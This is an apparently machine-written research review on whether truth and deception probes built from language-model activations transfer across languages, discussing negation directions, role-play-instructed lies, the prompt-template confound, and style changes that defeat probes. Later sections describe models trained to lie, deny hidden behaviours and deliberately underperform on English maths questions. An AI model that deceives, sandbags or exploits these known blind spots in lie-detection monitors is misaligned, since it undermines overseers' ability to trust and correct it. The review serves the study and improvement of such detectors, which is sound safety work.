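Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ if the dataset's statements are affirmative and $-1$ if they are negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ depends on the product $\tau_{ij}p_i$, which is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. For example, "Bhopal is not in India" is false, but "Bhopal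 is in India" is true, so the negated statement lies at $\mu_i-t_G+t_P$.

True affirmative statements therefore lie at $t_G+t_P$ from their mean, and true negated statements at $t_G-t_P$ from theirs. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G+t_P$. How well it separates negated statements depends on

$$(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If the two directions have equal length, the probe can't separate true from false negated statements at all. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

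Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem. The researchers fit $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares after subtracting each dataset's mean. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and of true and false ones, the solution is simple. Let $d_A$ be the average step from the mean to the true statements in affirmative datasets, and $d_N$ the same step in negated ones. Then

$$t_G=\tfrac12(d_A+d_N),\qquad t_P=\tfrac12(d_A-d_N)$$

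On English topics left out of training, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

### How TTPD works

Bürger and colleagues call their probe TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. They train it in four steps:

1. Fit $t_G$ as above.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements. Its weights give a polarity direction $q$, which points from negated to affirmative.
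3. Reduce each training activation to two numbers, its projections onto $t_G$ and $q$.
4. Train a second logistic regression on these pairs of numbers, this time with the truth labels.

The projection onto $q$ is there because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. TTPD is still a linear probe, with the score

$$\alpha\,t_G^\top a+\beta\,q^\top a+b$$

The last step learns only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$. A plain logistic regression on the same model learns 4,096 weights and a bias at once, so it can more easily fit quirks of the English training sentences.

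The first step subtracts each dataset's mean, but TTPD doesn't subtract a mean when it classifies a new statement. Its accuracy on German therefore depends on the threshold as well as the direction.

### The German test

The English data covers six topics: the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, the symbols of elements, the classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Bürger and colleagues took the first 50 statements on each topic, along with their negations, and translated them into German with DeepL, a machine translation service. The first author, a native German speaker, checked all 600 translations.

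"Truth is Universal" compares TTPD with logistic regression, a mass-mean probe with a learned threshold, and Contrast Consistent Search (CCS). Without using truth labels, CCS takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction that classifies them in a logically consistent way. On English topics left out of training, average accuracy was 93.9% for TTPD, 94.6% for logistic regression, 92.2% for the mass-mean probe and 84.8% for CCS. TTPD's accuracy was a few percentage points lower on German than on English. The paper repeats the analysis on five more models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and describes the results as similar.

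The negated statements are the harder half of the German data. A probe could classify affirmative statements correctly by detecting that "Bhopal" and "Indien" belong together, but the same rule would give the wrong answer on negated ones. German also expresses negation in more than one way. In "Die Stadt Sambhaji Nagar liegt nicht in China", the negation is a separate word, "nicht", as in English, while in "Feuer braucht keinen Sauerstoff zum Brennen" (fire needs no oxygen to burn), it is part of the determiner "keinen".

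German is an easy target language in other respects, because it is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet, and hardly changes many of the words that decide whether a statement is true. In the test item "John Atanasoff lebte in den U.S.A.", the name and the country look the same as in English. Chemical symbols are also identical. Success on German is therefore weak evidence that probes generalize to Hindi or Thai, where almost every token differs.

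With 50 statements per dataset and accuracy near 90%, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points is meaningful only when averaged over many datasets.

The probes may also have been trained on the English originals of the German statements, since the paper doesn't mention removing them. The training set has the same number of statements from each dataset, and the smallest dataset, on animals, has 164. If every dataset contributed 164, the training data would include the originals of all 50 German animal statements but only about 11% of the originals for cities. Comparing the German results for the two topics could show whether this overlap helped the probes.

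Even without the English originals in their training data, the probes may have seen the same topics. The researchers' description suggests, but doesn't confirm, that they trained the probes for the German test on all six topics. In English, they found that statements about cities stay linearly separable after removing $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, which they attribute to features that track truth only within one topic. A probe trained on English statements about cities could use such features on German ones. In that case, the fair comparison would be with accuracy on unseen English statements about familiar topics, which is probably higher than accuracy on unseen topics.

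### Could German have its own truth direction?

Language could mislead a probe in the same way as negation. Suppose that the activations contain a further term,

$$\hat a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P+\tau\ell\,t_S$$

where $\ell$ is $+1$ for English and $-1$ for German. In English data $\ell$ never changes, so nothing in the data distinguishes $t_G$ from $t_S$, and a probe would learn $t_G+t_S$ as its general truth direction. The corresponding direction in German would be $t_G-t_S$. If $t_S$ were as long as $t_G$, the English probe would fail in German just as an affirmative-only probe fails on negation.

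Bürger and colleagues looked for more directions of this kind. For each dataset, they subtracted the mean and then averaged the true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. For English affirmative and negated statements, the first two components explained more than 60% of the variance and matched $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding the German statements didn't produce a significant third component.

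This makes a large $t_S$ unlikely, but a modest one would be hard to see. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $t_G+t_S$ and $t_G-t_S$, and $t_S$ is perpendicular to the other two directions, then

$$\frac{\lVert t_S\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2}=\tan^2\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

With equal numbers of English and German datasets, this is also the ratio of the variances along the two directions. At 60 degrees, the third component would have a third of the general component's variance and might well stand out. At 37 degrees, the angle between topic vectors in different languages, it would have only a ninth and could easily be hard to distinguish from the remaining components, which together account for up to 40% of the variance. Yet in the earlier worked example, a 37-degree rotation reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, which is comparable to the gap on German.

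### Threshold errors in English

Some of the gap could also come from the threshold. Bürger and colleagues found a threshold error on English statements about cities, and the same error occurred on negated statements about cities and about Spanish words. In each of these datasets, almost all errors had the same truth label. On statements about inventors, such as "Ernesto Blanco did not live in the U.S.", the direction itself separated true from false poorly.

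In their role-play test, TTPD's direction separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, but the probe still misclassified about 8 of the 104 clear replies, and 6 to 8 of those were lies. Logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.86 and made about 22 errors. The researchers suggest that TTPD's direction generalises better because the probe learns it before the threshold, but that this makes the threshold harder to get right.

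Splitting TTPD's German errors by truth label would help distinguish a misplaced threshold from a rotated direction. If nearly all the errors were on false statements, for instance, a misplaced threshold would be the likely explanation.

### Separate probes in sixteen languages

Bürger and colleagues trained every probe on English, so they had no German-trained probe to show how high accuracy on German could be. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each of 16 languages but never applied one language's probe to another. They used Google Translate to translate 1,496 affirmative statements about cities, put a translated instruction before each one, and trained on 80% of them. They used five small models from early 2024.

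| Language | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Burmese | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Turkmen | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kazakh | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hawaiian | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Kannada | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Telugu | 0.72 | 0.46 |
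| Tamil | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |

These accuracies appear to come from each model's final layer. The within-language probe does practically as well in German as in English. If that also holds for LLaMA3-8B, the few points that TTPD lost in German came from an imperfect direction or threshold rather than from missing information. In Tamil or Oriya, models like these may contain little information for an English probe to find.

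Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data in each language, but this can't fully explain it. The Qwen models come from a Chinese company, yet Qwen-7B's probe scored 0.98 in French and only 0.88 in Chinese. One possible reason is that French usually keeps a city's English spelling, while Chinese has to transcribe it, and a model may not recognise an obscure city in transcription. The researchers acknowledge that the machine translations could also be a source of error.

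Of the scores below 0.5, the lowest is 0.33, for Burmese in Qwen-0.5B. With about 299 test statements, that is nearly six standard errors below chance, so it is very unlikely to be bad luck. A likely cause is the random split. The cities data generally contains two statements about each city, one true and one false, so about 80% of the test statements have a partner with the opposite label in the training set. A probe that finds no usable truth signal and instead memorises each city's training label will get most of those wrong. If so, the low scores don't indicate a reversed truth direction, and they may understate what the models encode. Keeping both statements about a city on the same side of the split would avoid the problem.

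In the languages with the most data, accuracy rose clearly through the layers and sometimes peaked around layer 11. In the other languages, it stayed flat or rose only slightly.

### Similar directions and transfer

Li and colleagues also compared the probes' weights across languages. Their clearest figures come from Qwen-1.8B on a second dataset of 1,000 hotel reviews. The reviews come from a corpus of deceptive opinions, but the researchers used them to classify sentiment, so this isn't a test of deception. In most layers, the German and French weights had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English weights, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya typically stayed below 0.3. The researchers report the same pattern for the statements about cities.

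An English probe could still work in Tamil despite these cosines. In the earlier worked example, an English probe would reach 88% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96 at a cosine of 0.6, and 73% and 0.80 at a cosine of 0.3. Uneven noise could change both results considerably.

The weights are also noisy estimates. Qwen-1.8B has 2,048 numbers per activation, and the researchers had only 800 training reviews per language, so many different weight vectors would fit the reviews equally well. Two English probes trained on different halves of the reviews might have a cosine well below 1. If it were 0.7, a cosine of 0.6 between German and English would be near the highest one could expect. Noise matters even more for a probe that performs at chance. Its weights mostly reflect random variation in the training sample, so its low similarity to the English probe is weak evidence about where the model encodes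 truth.

The statements about cities are all affirmative, so each probe learns some mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$. Probes for two languages could have similar weights because both detect that a city and a country belong together, and both could then fail on negated sentences.

### Why negation is the hard case

Negation reverses the truth of a sentence while leaving nearly all of its words in place, so it separates truth from several properties that usually accompany it, including how probable the text is. A discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to English sentences is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. For example, the model assigns a higher probability to "The city of Beijing is not in China" than to most true negations. A probe that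 detected likely text would tend to score the false statements in these sets above the true ones, yet truth probes often generalise well to them.

Whether a truth probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative English statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on unseen affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well.

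The formula for affirmative-only probes predicts this, because the variance along each truth direction is roughly proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ only about 0.1, so the difference is negative and the ranking reverses. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their main analysis on the closely related LLaMA3-8B, each explained about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and the share explained by $t_P$ was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is part of a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

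This experiment used only English, but it suggests a risk for other languages. If a model needs a few more layers to process negation in a language it has seen less of, a probe trained on English, at a layer that works well for English, could still call true negated statements false and false ones true in that language. If the probe classified 98% of affirmative statements correctly but only 2% of negated ones, its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both would be 50%, the same as if the model encoded nothing about truth. A cross-lingual test should therefore report results separately for affirmative and negated statements.

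Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct and ended in "Answer:", the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to those for the statement on its own. They stayed closely aligned when the prompt included the question but not "Answer:". Training a probe on plain English sentences and testing it on a German prompt that asks for a verdict would therefore change both the language and the prompt format.

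In English, layer-25 probes trained on simple statements about cities worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on counting statements still reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the model's activations contained some information about whether these statements were true. The German test used only simple statements, so it doesn't show whether probes transfer between languages on harder ones.

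### An English "not" in other languages

A truth probe can handle negation in another language only if the model represents that negation in a way the probe can use. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026) provides causal evidence that models share much of this representation across languages. The researchers wrote sentence pairs that differ only in negation, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". They averaged the difference between the negated and affirmative activations over 150 pairs per language. Then, as the model translated a sentence, they added or subtracted a multiple of this average difference from the source sentence's activations.

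If the direction controls negation, adding it should make the model translate an affirmative sentence as a negated one, and subtracting it should remove a negation. The researchers counted a success only if the output was also in the right language, wasn't degenerate text, and kept the rest of the content. Across six models and four languages, the English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically had no effect. The researchers also tested three models on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and the English direction succeeded at least 85% of the time in each language.

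Transfer was weaker for some language pairs. The French direction added negation to Vietnamese sentences in 45% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, and removed negation from English sentences in 43% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B.

The negation directions for different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82 (angles of about 61 to 35 degrees), so directions can be quite far from parallel and still have much the same effect on the model.

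The direction in these experiments corresponds to TTPD's polarity direction $q$ with the sign reversed, not to $t_G$. The results make it more plausible that TTPD's adjustment for negated sentences would work in other languages. They are less informative about truth itself, because a model can translate "Bhopal is not in India" into Hindi correctly without working out whether the sentence is true.

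## Tests on lies that models were led to tell in several languages

Translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true, but it may change whether it is a lie, because that depends on what the model represents as true while it answers in the new language. To test a deception probe in a second language, a researcher therefore has to get the model to lie in that language and check that it knows the right answer there. *Rift*, a preprint by Petr Nyoma, appears to contain the only published test of this kind. Nyoma trained a probe on a small model's English lies about capital cities and reports an AUROC of 1.000 on the model's lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

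### How the test works

The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The test has five steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question about a capital city. Its correct answer is the honest example.
2. Ask about the same fact with an instruction to play a role. The instruction sets up a story in which the correct answer is wrong and tells the model to stay in character. The resulting false answer is the lie.
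3. Take the activation about 65% of the way through the layers and compare it with the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, called anchors. The 48 cosine similarities become a code that replaces the activation.
4. Standardise the codes and train a logistic regression on the English ones to separate lies from honest answers.
5. Apply this probe, without retraining, to codes from the other four languages.

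In an English experiment with the same model, Nyoma kept only the 18 of 30 facts that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but falsely when in the role. The preprint doesn't give the corresponding numbers for the other languages.

The anchors are there because Nyoma also compares different models, whose activations have different lengths and can't share a probe directly. In a test within one model they aren't necessary, and they change less than one might expect. If $h$ is the activation and $a_k$ the activation for anchor $k$, the code consists of

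$$r_k=\frac{a_k^\top h}{\lVert a_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Standardising subtracts a mean $m_k$ from each $r_k$ and divides by a standard deviation $s_k$. The probe's score is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{48} w_k\,\frac{r_k-m_k}{s_k}+b \;=\; u^\top\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}+c,\qquad u=\sum_{k=1}^{48}\frac{w_k}{s_k}\,\frac{a_k}{\lVert a_k\rVert}$$

where $c$ collects the constants. This is still a linear probe, applied to activations scaled to length 1, and its direction $u$ is a weighted sum of the anchors' directions. Anything in a Chinese activation that is perpendicular to all 48 English anchors has no effect on the score, apart from the scaling.

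Nyoma reports no accuracy for the cross-lingual test, so a threshold error could have gone unnoticed. It also reports no within-language probes, but the cross-lingual AUROC is perfect, so there is no loss to explain. The main uncertainty is which difference between the two classes the probe detects.

### The role-play instruction

Every lie in this test follows an instruction to play a role, and no honest answer does. To see why this matters, suppose that the activation is

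$$x=m_L+y\,d_L+s\,r_L+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for a lie and $-1$ for an honest answer, and $s$ is $+1$ after a role-play instruction and $-1$ after a plain question. The vector $d_L$ is the contribution of lying in language $L$, and $r_L$ is the contribution of the instruction. In these data $s$ always equals $y$, so a probe learns some mixture of the two contributions, and more data of this kind cannot separate them.

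Suppose the English probe can't detect lying in German, so $w^\top d_L=0$, but the role-play instruction raises the score by 1.5 and a plain question lowers it by 1.5. With the standard deviation of 0.5 from the earlier examples, the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt2\times1.5/0.5)$, which rounds to 1.000. If the model gave both honest and false answers to the same role-play prompt, this probe would separate them no better than chance.

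Nyoma doesn't specify whether the role-play instruction was in the target language or stayed in English around a translated question. If it stayed in English, the probe could have detected the same English words in the prompts for all five languages, so the signal may not have had to transfer between languages.

It is also unclear whether the activation comes from the end of the prompt or the end of the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt could detect at most a plan to lie, because the model hasn't lied yet, and it might detect only the instruction to lie. A probe at the end of the answer could instead detect that the answer is false. Nyoma compares lies with genuine mistakes elsewhere in the preprint, but not in the cross-lingual test.

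One of the English results fits the simpler explanation. Nyoma trained another probe on the same model's role-play lies about geography and tested it on lies about science. Its AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer and lowest at the last. A model needs several layers to retrieve a fact and more to compare it with a claim, so a near-perfect score in the first few layers probably reflects something easier to detect, such as the presence of a role-play instruction. Similarly, a classifier can identify a sentence's language after one layer.

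Nyoma acknowledges that the shared template could explain transfer between topics, and notes that the lies in all these tests are instructed. The template could also explain transfer between languages, but Nyoma calls the cross-lingual result the strongest and best controlled of the transfer results, citing a control for prompt length.

### Why padding doesn't settle it

The lie prompts are longer than the honest ones because they contain the role-play instruction. Nyoma therefore added filler to each honest prompt until it was as long as its matching lie prompt, which raised the honest prompts' average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens. With this change made in all five languages, the English probe still had an AUROC of 1.000 in the other four languages.

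This makes prompt length an unlikely explanation, but now only the honest prompts contain filler, about 30 tokens on average. In a separate English experiment, the filler was the word "Note:" repeated. A probe that detected such filler could score 1.000 in every language without detecting lies or role-play.

Nyoma's comparison of models shows that filler can affect activations considerably. Without padding, a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3-mini, which is from another model family. With padding, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, meaning the probe's ranking was almost completely reversed. Transfer between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a third model, SmolLM2-1.7B, survived, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because the filler may have caused it.

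A better control would put the honest answers in a role-play of the same length, such as one about a geography teacher who answers correctly. The probe then couldn't separate the lies from the honest answers just by detecting role-play.

### Evidence that probes detect the instruction

An English experiment shows that a probe can score almost perfectly yet be insensitive to whether the model lied. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, each under two system prompts (instructions the model receives before the user's question), one requesting an honest answer and the other a false one. Probes on the last token of the reply had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for all four model sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

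The models often failed to lie. A simple text match found the right answer in 29% to 41% of the replies to the deceptive prompt. If the probe detected false answers, it should have scored these replies lower. Instead, its AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.998 when the deceptive examples were successful lies and 0.999 when they were failed ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the values were 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state that the deceptive prompt produces, which could be an intention to deceive or merely a trace of the instruction.

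The same could happen in Nyoma's test. If the model had ignored the role-play instruction in Russian and named the right capital, a probe that detects the instruction would still have classified the answer as a lie, and the AUROC would have been perfect. Reporting how often the model lied in each language, with separate probe scores for the answers where it was told to lie but didn't, would help to rule this out.

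A classifier trained only on the replies wouldn't reveal the problem. Kumar trained one on word frequencies, and its AUROC was near chance, between about 0.48 and 0.56 depending on the model. Its input can't have included the system prompts, because they would have shown which replies were lies. The probe had indirect access to those prompts through attention, so a wording-only baseline for a test like this needs the whole prompt as well as the reply.

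In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) removed the confound without finding a new kind of lie. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half were honest answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both answers to a question after the same character's system prompt and had the model process them. The prompt no longer predicts the label, so a probe has to use the answer.

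Many of the eight existing probes the researchers tested failed in this setting. The researchers also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it, such as how probable the model finds an answer or whether the answer follows a formatting instruction. Every existing probe failed on at least one of these datasets. A new probe, trained on simple facts and on examples where the correct answer breaks an instruction, passed all three.

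They define a lie more broadly than usual, as any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief, even if the model is playing a flat-earther as requested. But the method doesn't depend on this definition, and it would work well with Nyoma's data. Placing the right and wrong capitals after the same role-play instruction, in each language, would show whether the probe still detects a difference between them.

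### Changing the form of the lie

Nyoma tested whether the probe depends on the role-play wording, but only across models. The second way of inducing lies was a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on role-play lies and tested on bluffs, or the reverse, had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. The preprint reports 16 of 18 results as significant in one place and 17 in another.

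A probe that detected only the exact role-play template probably wouldn't do this well on bluffs, so this one seems to detect something broader. But both formats instruct the model to deceive, and the probe could be detecting those instructions. Nyoma doesn't report the equivalent test across languages, such as training on English role-play and testing on Russian bluffs. The drop from near-perfect scores to 0.873 within a family, with no change of language, suggests that the format of the lie matters a good deal.

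The wording of the training prompt can affect a probe's performance more than anything else. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had processed a factual statement after an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The researchers left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe usually couldn't tell whether the statement was true. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

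They then tested probes on ten datasets of richer deception. A probe with generic prompts about honest and deceptive people had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, had 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, and raised the AUROC for lies under social pressure from 0.374 to 0.697. The scores for these best prompts are optimistic because the researchers chose each prompt by its score on the test data. On new synthetic examples of 16 types of deception, the probe that targeted the right type beat the generic one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8.

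Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the information that the generic probe missed. The generic probe used the wrong direction, and a direction error between languages would look the same. Natarajan and colleagues worked only in English and name other languages as an open question. A German version of the training prompts could differ in tone and emphasis as well as language, so it could produce a noticeably different probe even if the model represented deception identically in both languages.

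Kumar found an even larger effect from changing the type of deception. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. A probe trained on role-play deception had an AUROC of 0.774 on instructed false answers but only 0.222 on answers that contradicted the estimated belief. The individual numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the six transfers between types average 0.42 in one of Kumar's tables and 0.60 in another that supposedly repeats the same test.

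### Changing only the style

Even a change of style can defeat an English probe. Kumar added the same style instruction to the honest and deceptive prompts, such as a request to answer like a pirate or in a robotic monotone, and tested the existing probes without retraining. The eight styles lowered the AUROC as follows:

| Gemma 3 model | No style instruction | Mean over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
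| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar suggests that the largest model does worst because it follows the style instructions most closely, which overwrites the features the probe relies on. To fix this, Kumar added examples in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data. On the other four styles, the new probes had a mean AUROC of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

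However, most of the recovery on the 27B model came from a change of layer. Kumar selected the layer again when training the new probe and moved from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles had a mean AUROC of 0.921 on the four held-out styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The extra training data added only 0.062.

The difference between layers 27 and 34 is another reason to test transfer across languages at several layers. Adding lies in a few languages to the training data might also help in languages that the probe hasn't seen, as adding styles did, but nobody seems to have tried this with deception probes. Neither change would remove the template confound. Kumar's improved probes were still trained on honest and deceptive instructions, and Kumar thinks it more likely that they got better at detecting the instruction than at detecting deception.

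Answering like a pirate could ruin one probe while answering in Chinese did no damage to another, but the models, layers and prompts all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a perfect result after a change as large as switching to Chinese is more plausible if the probe detects a simple feature, such as the presence of a role-play instruction, than if it detects a subtle one like deception.

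### Lies without an instruction to lie

The lies that matter most for safety are those that nobody asked the model to tell. *Liars' Bench*, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes several kinds of lies in English to test whether detectors work on kinds they weren't trained on. Some follow an instruction to deceive. In others, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, or picks a different answer than it does under neutral conditions. The dataset also includes models that researchers trained to lie.

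In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report that activation probes and a detector that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many settings. They also found errors in the labels for the lies about harmful requests. More broadly, they object that a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or learned a reflex, in which case there is no lie to detect.

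To address this, the researchers trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and confirmed that each model's written reasoning acknowledged the behaviour that the model denied. One set of models, for example, assumes that the user is female, uses French feminine endings accordingly, and then denies having any information about the user's gender. On lies that a prompt had requested from the original models, the probes and the probability-based detector had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

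A similar gap appears without activation probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They identified lies much as Ren and colleagues did, by comparing answers with and without pressure. GPT-5 then checked the labels and changed about a quarter of them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning.

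Transfer between settings depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. A translated setting keeps much of its surface similarity to the original, so a detector could transfer between languages even if it doesn't transfer between types of lie.

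Instructed and spontaneous lies also differ in when a probe can detect them. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were 91% to 93% accurate on activations from the model's response, but only 54% to 58% accurate on those from the last token of the prompt, where there was little sign of whether the model would deceive. When a model is instructed to lie, the prompt already reveals the label. A probe that only detects the prompt would therefore be less likely to pass a cross-lingual test on spontaneous lies.

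Transfer also depended on which kind of deception the probe was trained on. At layer 35, a probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly, while a probe trained on the prompts for instructed deception reached 87% on spontaneous cases. The second probe was at chance on spontaneous cases at layers 20 and 25. If this holds more generally, spontaneous English lies would be better initial training data for a multilingual probe than instructed ones.

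### Trying to switch lying on and off

If the probe's direction controlled whether the model lies, adding it to an honest run should produce a lie, and subtracting it from a lying run should restore the truth. Nyoma tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B at a range of layers and strengths, using the average difference between lying and honest activations as the direction. Adding it didn't produce a plausible false answer for any of eight facts, and subtracting it didn't restore the correct answer in any of eight cases. A direction from the bluffing game did no better.

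Nyoma at first used a looser measure, which counted any answer without the correct word as a success, and recorded eight successes out of eight. But the model had answered "Harmony" instead of Mercury and "Snowfall" instead of Everest, and the surrounding text was incoherent and read like fiction. At moderate strength, the model tended to answer that it wasn't sure. Nyoma interprets these results to mean that the direction carries information about deception but can't generate it.

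One would also expect the fictional tone if the direction mostly encoded role-play. The failure doesn't prove this, because a probe can detect a feature along a direction that has little effect on the output, and eight trials can't rule out a success rate as high as about 30%. But it means the probe lacks the kind of causal support that exists for negation.

### The nearest multilingual work

Other multilingual studies of deception don't test activation probes. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) compares how well language models detect deception in English and German texts whose writers argued for or against their own beliefs. The patterns were similar in both languages, but prompts that asked the model to reason step by step often produced much higher false positive rates in German. The models judged only the text, so the results don't show whether an English probe would work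 on the models' activations.

In one of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, deception depends on language. The model deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English and does its best in every other language. They used it to test whether detectors could catch the model denying this, not whether a probe transfers between languages. If a probe were tested on the model's English and German answers to the same maths problem, it could succeed just by detecting English, because the language predicts the label. A second model that underperformed only in German would make it possible to distinguish a probe for deception from a probe for English, because the probe for English would get the second model's labels backwards.

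## Tests on probes for wrong answers

Nyoma's test of lies covers only one small model. Four papers from 2026 test a related kind of probe, which predicts whether a model's own answer to a question is wrong. Together they cover about a dozen models and languages as different as German, Urdu, Arabic and Amharic. These probes, which the papers call hallucination detectors, are classifiers trained on a model's activations or on numbers derived from them, so they can fail in a new language for the same reasons as a truth or deception probe.

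A good error detector flags honest mistakes, which a good deception probe ignores. When a model lies about a fact it knows well, a deception probe can flag the lie while an error detector misses it. This is because the detector may rely on signs that the model is unsure, which may be absent when the model knows the right answer. Results from error detectors are therefore indirect evidence about deception probes. They show whether one signal related to truth stays the same across languages, but a deception probe may rely on a different signal.

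### English-trained detectors in four other languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered about 7,400 questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu about capitals, countries and official languages. They also answered about 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in all of these languages except Urdu.

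Each detector is a neural network with one hidden layer. It takes the model's final-layer activation at the first token of the answer. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. (A second version, which uses the output of the last attention layer, gave similar results.) Averaged over models and question sets, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Target language | Trained on target language | Trained on English | Trained on all languages |
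|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | German | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Factual | Hindi | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Factual | Bengali | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Factual | Urdu | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Multiple-choice | German | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice | Hindi | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Multiple-choice | Bengali | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

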